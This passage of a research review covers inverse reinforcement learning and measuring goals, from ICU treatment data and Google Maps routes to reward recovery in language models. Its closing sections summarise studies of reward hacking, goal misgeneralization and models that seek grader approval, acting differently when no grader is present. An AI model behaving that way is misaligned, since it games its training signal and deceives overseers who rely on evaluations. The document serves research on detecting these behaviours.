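*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which missing data makes correct decisions look like mistakes. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data set omits blood pressure. Fitting a soft-optimal planner with a temperature of 1 assigns B a value $\log 3$ (about 1.10) higher than A for every patient, so a quarter of the decisions appear to be mistakes.

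Data on more patients wouldn't correct this error, because the records are equally consistent with careless doctors and with perfect doctors who had information missing from the records. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts, then ask how much missing information would make their decisions look nearly optimal.

Their method adds an adjustment to the reward for each patient's stay:

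$$r(x,a)+\sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state, $a$ is the treatment, and $r$ is a reward that all patients share. Each $\mu_k$ is a possible recorded state, and $\kappa$ is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at $\mu_k$ and fades with distance from it. The number $z_{k,a}$ makes treatment $a$ more or less attractive for one patient when the recorded state is close to $\mu_k$. It is constant throughout the patient's stay, whereas the hidden influences on Harold Zurcher in Rust's model changed independently every month.

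The program first infers the shared reward with every $z$ set to zero, so that the recorded information explains as much of the behaviour as possible. It then freezes that reward and adjusts the $z$'s to match the remaining decisions, with a penalty that keeps the $z$'s small. The average total size of the $z$'s per stay is the measure of missing information.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents, so they knew what information was hidden. In the navigation tasks, the agent turns left or right depending on something the investigator can't see. In the cancer task, a simulated doctor decides each month, for up to 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy. The researchers then used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure, in which clinicians chose every hour between fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

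| Data | Information available to the investigator | Actions matched without adjustments | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns with one hidden cause | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns with separate hidden causes | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
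| Simulated cancer | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

(The navigation figures count only the places where the hidden information matters.)

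The simulation results are encouraging, because two turns with one hidden cause need about the same adjustment as a single turn, while two turns with separate causes need roughly twice as much. In the intensive-care data, adding features that barely predict treatment hardly changes the measure, but adding all the recorded features reduces it by more than half.

The rise from 63% to 89% is much weaker evidence that intensive-care doctors knew something that wasn't in the records. With 30 points and four possible treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers but, on average, only about 59 decisions. The penalty keeps many of those numbers near zero, but the program still fits them to the same decisions it is then compared with. Benac and colleagues report no held-out test and no error bars. If two doctors differed only in their habits, the method would also use adjustments to explain the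 difference.

The 5.63 is therefore an estimate of how much hidden information someone would have to assume to defend the doctors. A hospital can use it as a sign that its data may be too limited for judging treatment decisions, but not to determine whether the doctors were right.

### Routes on real roads

A mapping service can tolerate some of this ambiguity because it mainly needs to recommend routes that people will like. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred route preferences on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. Assuming that travellers always take the best route keeps the computation small, while allowing for random choices is more robust but takes far more computation. Their method allows for randomness over a limited number of steps and assumes the best route after that, so the investigator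 can choose how much computation to use.

Google measures route quality by how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is relative, so if half of the recommendations had matched before, 58 to 62% would match afterwards. Travellers may also have taken some of those routes because the app suggested them, in which case the match rate would partly measure the app's influence.

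Most of the model's parameters belong to individual stretches of road, so the inferred "preference" can reflect errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data treated a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave that stretch a large positive reward. This improved the recommendations, but the drivers had no special preference for that road. They knew the gate was open, which Google's map didn't show.

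An earlier study by Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report its success on held-out routes as nearly 80%, which is the average share of the distance on which the predicted and actual routes agree. Always predicting the quickest route scores 72%, so the inferred preferences add about seven percentage points. Rawat and Rust also discuss a later study of taxis in Shanghai. They think it worked because roads are predictable (a left turn reliably takes the driver left) and because the researchers wanted only to match observed routes, not to forecast behaviour under new conditions.

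### Bus engines and car taxes

Economists usually do want such forecasts, so they use models with far fewer free parameters. Rust described Zurcher's engine replacements with two costs, then compared this simple model with one where the running cost could take any value in each of the 90 mileage bands. The flexible model raised the log-likelihood from about −300 to −262. Adding 88 useless parameters would raise it by about 44 on average through chance alone, so the gain of 38 is no reason to reject the simple model. The check is rough, though, because the 104 buses had only 60 engine replacements in total.

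The more flexible model also weakens the evidence that Zurcher planned ahead. That evidence came from a model with a linear cost curve. When the curve can take any shape, the model is saturated, and a short-sighted Zurcher fits exactly as well as a far-sighted one. The evidence for foresight depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a simple way with mileage. This is plausible for a bus, but the support for it comes from knowledge of engines, not from the replacement records.

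The task is harder for the Danish car-tax model of Gillingham and colleagues, because a tax cut changes the prices that everyone else pays. If new cars become cheaper, used cars lose value, which affects when their owners sell or scrap them. For each tax rate, the model therefore has to find prices at which every used car has a buyer or is scrapped.

Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash-testing a policy before anyone adopts it. The comparison is good, but engineers trust simulated crashes because they have also crashed real cars. Rawat and Rust cite no comparison between the Danish forecasts and the effects of a real tax change, and a good fit to car ownership under the old tax can't substitute for one.

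### Forecasts checked against what happened

A few economists have been able to check a fitted model's forecasts against later behaviour. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues surveyed how people travelled to work. They fitted a logit model in which the value of each way of travelling depended on features such as its cost and duration. They then added the railway as an option, with its own cost and travel times, and forecast how many commuters would use it. The model covered a single choice rather than a sequence, but they used it to predict demand for a service that nobody in the data had used.

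Kenneth Train gives the results for 631 commuters in his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*.

| Way of travelling to work | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden's forecast of 6.3% for BART's share was much closer to the actual 6.2% than the official forecast of 15%, though it was partly luck that it came so close. The actual share represents 39 BART riders and has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the data clearly rule out 15% but can't distinguish a forecast of 6.3% from one of 5.5% or 7%.

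The table also leaves out the prediction for walking to a BART station, which McFadden's group had originally treated as a separate option. The model overpredicted the number of people who would do so by a factor of twelve. The group traced the error mainly to the neighbourhoods around the stations, where walking was a different experience from walking to a bus stop. They had estimated how much a minute's walk deterred people from walks to the bus, then applied that estimate to walks to BART. They could not have found the problem in the original data, because nobody had yet walked to a BART station.

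Researchers can also check a model with a randomised experiment, by fitting it to the control group and predicting what the treated group will do. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006 with a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. Families in the control group received no payments, but the wages their children could earn varied from family to family. A payment for attending school reduces the income a family loses when a child studies instead of working, so Todd and Wolpin could use the response to wages to predict the response to payments. This works only if parents treat a peso from the government like a peso of lost earnings.

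Rawat and Rust report that the model accurately predicted how the treated families changed their behaviour. They report the same of a 2026 model by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of how people read serial fiction one episode at a time. To identify the rewards, Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get zero reward once they quit a story. They used the fitted model to compare ways of charging, and concluded that a publisher would earn more by making the weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones.

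These successes are stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the predictions could easily have failed. But we can't tell from a handful of published successes how often such forecasts go wrong. Rawat and Rust themselves say that structural models predict well when their identifying assumptions are at least approximately correct, and an economist often learns whether the assumptions were correct only after the policy has changed.

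### When the goal is known

Field records are easier to interpret when the investigator knows what people want, which is nearly the case in professional sport. In the study of tennis serves by Anderson and colleagues (2025), the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust explain that the researchers still had to restrict the form of the servers' beliefs. Anderson and colleagues found that players choose suboptimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs about which serves win points.

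Few clinicians have a goal that can be specified with confidence. Jarrett and colleagues had to assign a value to a confident diagnosis and chose 2.5, but a clinician who valued it more would order more scans without being biased. Even in tennis, where the goal is clearer, a server may notice that her opponent is limping or standing too far to one side. If the records contain only the score and the direction of the serve, a good decision based on what she saw can look like the result of a mistaken belief.

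## Studies of artificial agents and language models

Researchers who train an artificial agent often know what reward they trained it on, and they can record its internal activity while it acts. They can therefore compare a fitted goal with the training reward, or look for signs of the goal in that activity.

### Goals that help with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the *intentional stance*. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits.

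MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. In a Markov decision process with $k$ actions, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{k}\Big)\Big]$$

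Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $U$ is the proposed goal, written as a reward, and $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for that reward with inverse temperature $\beta$. The method fits $\beta$, so it doesn't assume the agent is good at reaching the goal, and doubling every reward leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can always see the cheese, and it heads for it 80% of the time. The proposed goal gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best $\beta$ is $\log 2$, because the two outcomes differ by 2 and $e^{2\log 2}=4$, which matches the mouse's odds of 4 to 1. The average log-probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between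 two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative.

The score is the numerator of the completeness formula, with log loss as the error and random guessing as the naive rule. The fitted goal is 100% complete for both the 80% mouse and the perfect one, because nobody could use the cheese's position to predict either mouse better. A low score can therefore mean either that the goal is wrong or that the agent is erratic.

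To calculate the score, a computer adjusts $\beta$ in the same way that maximum causal entropy adjusts its weights, until the soft-optimal policy earns the same average reward as the agent. This search has only one peak, so it can't stop at the wrong one. When the goal is unknown, the computer also adjusts a neural network that represents the reward. That search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

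### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on simulated agents in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff along the top edge. The agent receives a reward of 10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

| Agent | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
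|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Acts at random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Acts at random 50% of the time | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Acts at random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. An optimal agent also goes to the nearest goal squares and ignores the others, so a reward for only the nearest squares predicts its path better than the true reward does and scores higher despite being wrong. With one goal square, the search found a reward that scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, so it had probably got stuck at a local optimum.

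The agent that acts at random 10% of the time pursues the true reward on at least 90% of its moves, yet it scores only 2.4 for that reward. This is probably because the assumed errors are those of a soft-optimal agent, which rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward, whereas this agent's random moves are as likely to take it towards the cliff as on a harmless detour.

### What the score depends on

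A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables the goal can refer to. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal can refer to its own actions, because some reward then fits it exactly. They conclude that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very useful. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over outcomes, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. But if the investigator leaves out the outcome that matters to the agent, the score can be misleadingly low.

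The score also depends on the situations the agent meets. Suppose a mouse always heads for cheese on its left but chooses at random when the cheese is on its right. The mouse scores 0.13 if the cheese is on the left half the time, and 0.49 if it is there 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment.

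A high score for a goal doesn't show whether the agent pursues it as an end or as a means. Suppose a mouse's moves affect its health only through whether it eats the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its score for getting cheese must then be at least as high as its score for staying healthy, even if it cares only about its health.

The score compares the goal only with random guessing, so it can't distinguish a desire for cheese from a mechanical rule, such as "turn towards the smell", that would predict the perfect mouse's behaviour just as well. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues addresses this by using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device".

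### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then train it further with a reward. A separate program called a *reward model* scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalising large departures from the original model. If this training fully succeeds, the probability of answer $o$ to prompt $x$ becomes

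$$\pi_{\text{new}}(o\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(o\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,o)/\beta\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is now the weight on the penalty. This is a soft-optimal policy with the original model as its default, much as a doctor might have guidelines as hers. Rearranging the formula gives a reward of $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Like the reward $\log\pi$, it exists whatever caused the behaviour. The useful test is therefore whether the inferred reward agrees with one the researchers already know.

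Three recent studies made that comparison. In each, researchers trained language models on a known reward, collected answers from before and after training, and inferred a reward that favours the later answers. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) took the known reward from a program that rates how toxic a text is. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models. All three groups also trained the original language model on the inferred reward.

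| Study | Language models | Agreement with the known reward | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | Seven, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters | AUC of 0.83 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.92 for one with 8 billion | Toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, except after the first round of fitting |
| Patel and colleagues | Four, with 135 to 410 million parameters | AUC of up to 0.92 | 6% of answers toxic, compared with 4% for the true reward and 9% for a standard method |
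| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 | GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the target model's 46–49% of the time |

(AUC measures how well a score sorts two groups, here toxic and harmless texts; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Recovery was weaker when Bou and colleagues used a reward for helpfulness instead. The AUC was 0.70 for both Llama models, so using the larger model did not improve recovery.

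An inferred reward can sort texts well and still be far from the true one. Patel and colleagues give extra weight to "failures", pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The version with the best AUC, 0.922, was at a distance of 0.822 from the true reward, where 0 means that the two agree apart from scale and a constant. Two standard methods sorted texts slightly less well (0.894 and 0.885) but came closer to the true reward, at 0.686 and 0.709. Patel and colleagues write that the failure-based version had the smallest distance, but in their results table its distance is larger than that of both standard methods.

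Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on the failures reduce the number of rewards that fit, but this doesn't guarantee that the remaining rewards are closer to the truth. The true reward might score two answers almost equally, and requiring their scores to be far apart would then exclude it. When the researchers used the true toxicity labels to help find failures, the distance fell to 0.628.

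Bou and colleagues inferred a probability distribution over rewards and updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs. When they retrained a language model on the reward from the first round, it learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent answers. The first pairs probably held little information about how to score nonsense, because the original and trained models both mostly wrote fluent text. Retraining revealed the problem because it pushed the model towards answers unlike those used in the fit.

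They regard the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous. For the smaller Llama model, the logarithm of the distribution's squared volume was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds. Because the reward has 2,048 weights, this difference means that the uncertainty about a typical weight was only about 16% smaller. Accuracy on pairs was 76% with one round and 75% with five. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same distribution however the investigator divided the data, so if both fits used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation.

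The distribution was more useful for detecting unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, uncertainty about the reward identified the affected answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity rating alone.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and don't aim to recover the exact one. Their retrained model achieved about 94% of the target model's improvement in true reward. Retraining roughly halved the original model's divergence from the target, from an already small 0.046 to 0.024. A method that copies the target's preferences without inferring a separate reward did slightly better on both measures, with 99% of the improvement and a divergence of 0.018. Reproducing the model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of its reward.

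The researchers then divided the inferred reward into thousands of features and looked for those that were unusually active in answers known to exploit a flaw in the reward model. Some of these features corresponded to padding and needless caveats, others to stock refusal phrases. Penalising them in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the change in behaviour could easily have failed to appear. But the researchers needed examples of the bad behaviour to find the features, so the method may miss flaws that nobody has noticed.

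### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with measurements of internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

The agent chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It always chose an optimal move on grids without inner walls, but did so 67% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its accuracy.

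When the researchers then blocked the way with a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time.

The agent might make these moves because it prefers keys, falsely believes it needs the key, or is following a habit picked up in training. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games.

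The researchers trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what each square contained and was right for about 70–75% of squares. It usually located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares, but missed many walls. Its accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with what it represented. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that some errors came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But a map with the goal misplaced at random would also make some wrong moves look right, so the 58% means little without a comparison to such maps. Over all moves, the real grid predicted the model's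 choices better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%).

Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. Its accuracy on all of the first five moves together was highest before the reasoning, at 7%. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but guessing from the goal's rough location could also beat that. The results are consistent with the model having a rough plan, but also with it representing only the general direction of the goal.

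A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the starting position was different. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the map or just before the answer. They therefore leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the behaviour.

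### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Some philosophers doubt that goal-directedness is a measurable property of a system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that scores like MacDermott and colleagues' describe only how well a formal model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. Each extra condition gives a different goal, and the same behaviour may fit many of them. They add that, on Dennett's view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a researcher who relies on that view can't expect to find the one true goal.

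Another objection is that the standard models treat an agent as if it were alone. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese, one may run away from it as a bluff. To interpret that move, an investigator must model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large.

One paper argues that looking inside an agent doesn't help identify its goal, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may contain no representation of cheese. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Classifiers given a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying which task it had learned.

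That experiment is weak support for such a broad claim. A network that sorts points into two groups is an odd example of a system with a goal, and failing to read raw weights doesn't show that other methods would fail. Arghal and colleagues read internal activity instead and could roughly locate the goal square. But the prompt included the square's position, so the model might have represented that position whether or not its goal was to reach it.

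Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate the reply that goal attributions are useful in practice even if the theory is unclear. They accept this if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already concede much of the point by describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. For problems of ability, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move, Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability.

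A score that depends on the investigator's choices can still be objective once those choices are fixed. Anyone who uses the same grid, actions and proposed goal will get 0.19 for the 80% mouse. Experiments can often test the details of a proposed goal too. An experimenter can replace the cheese with a yellow block, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, which is a reason to state a goal only as precisely as the evidence allows.

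Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the agents have. They acknowledge that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not be realistic later.

### A known reward and an unknown goal

The language-model studies treat the training reward as the correct answer, but an agent can learn to pursue something other than that reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a well-known experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in game levels where a coin always lay at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end, as capably as before. The 2026 study reproduces the effect in a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned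 to favour that position, although the reward was correct for every training question.

An investigator who saw the coin agent only in its training levels could explain its behaviour equally well with the goal "get the coin" or "reach the end". "Get the coin" matches the training reward, but "reach the end" predicts what the agent does once the coin moves. A method could therefore recover the training reward perfectly and still mispredict the agent's behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

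A model might also pursue the approval of whatever is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this would be hard to notice because such a model does what its grader rewards while a grader is present, but the training reward does not predict its behaviour when there is no grader.

When observing an animal, we can start from its likely drives. If a dog creeps towards an unattended plate, we can assume it wants food and infer that it thinks nobody is watching. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs. The paper doubts that reducing the error that training penalises, one obvious candidate for a goal, is concrete enough to work as a psychological goal.

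The training reward is the right standard for finding out what a developer rewarded, which may be all an auditor needs. To find out what the model pursues, researchers have to test it in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Arghal and colleagues did this on a small scale when they left a key in a maze without a door. The goal in the prompt gave the model no reason to fetch the key, but the model made detours for it, so the stated goal did not fully explain its moves.
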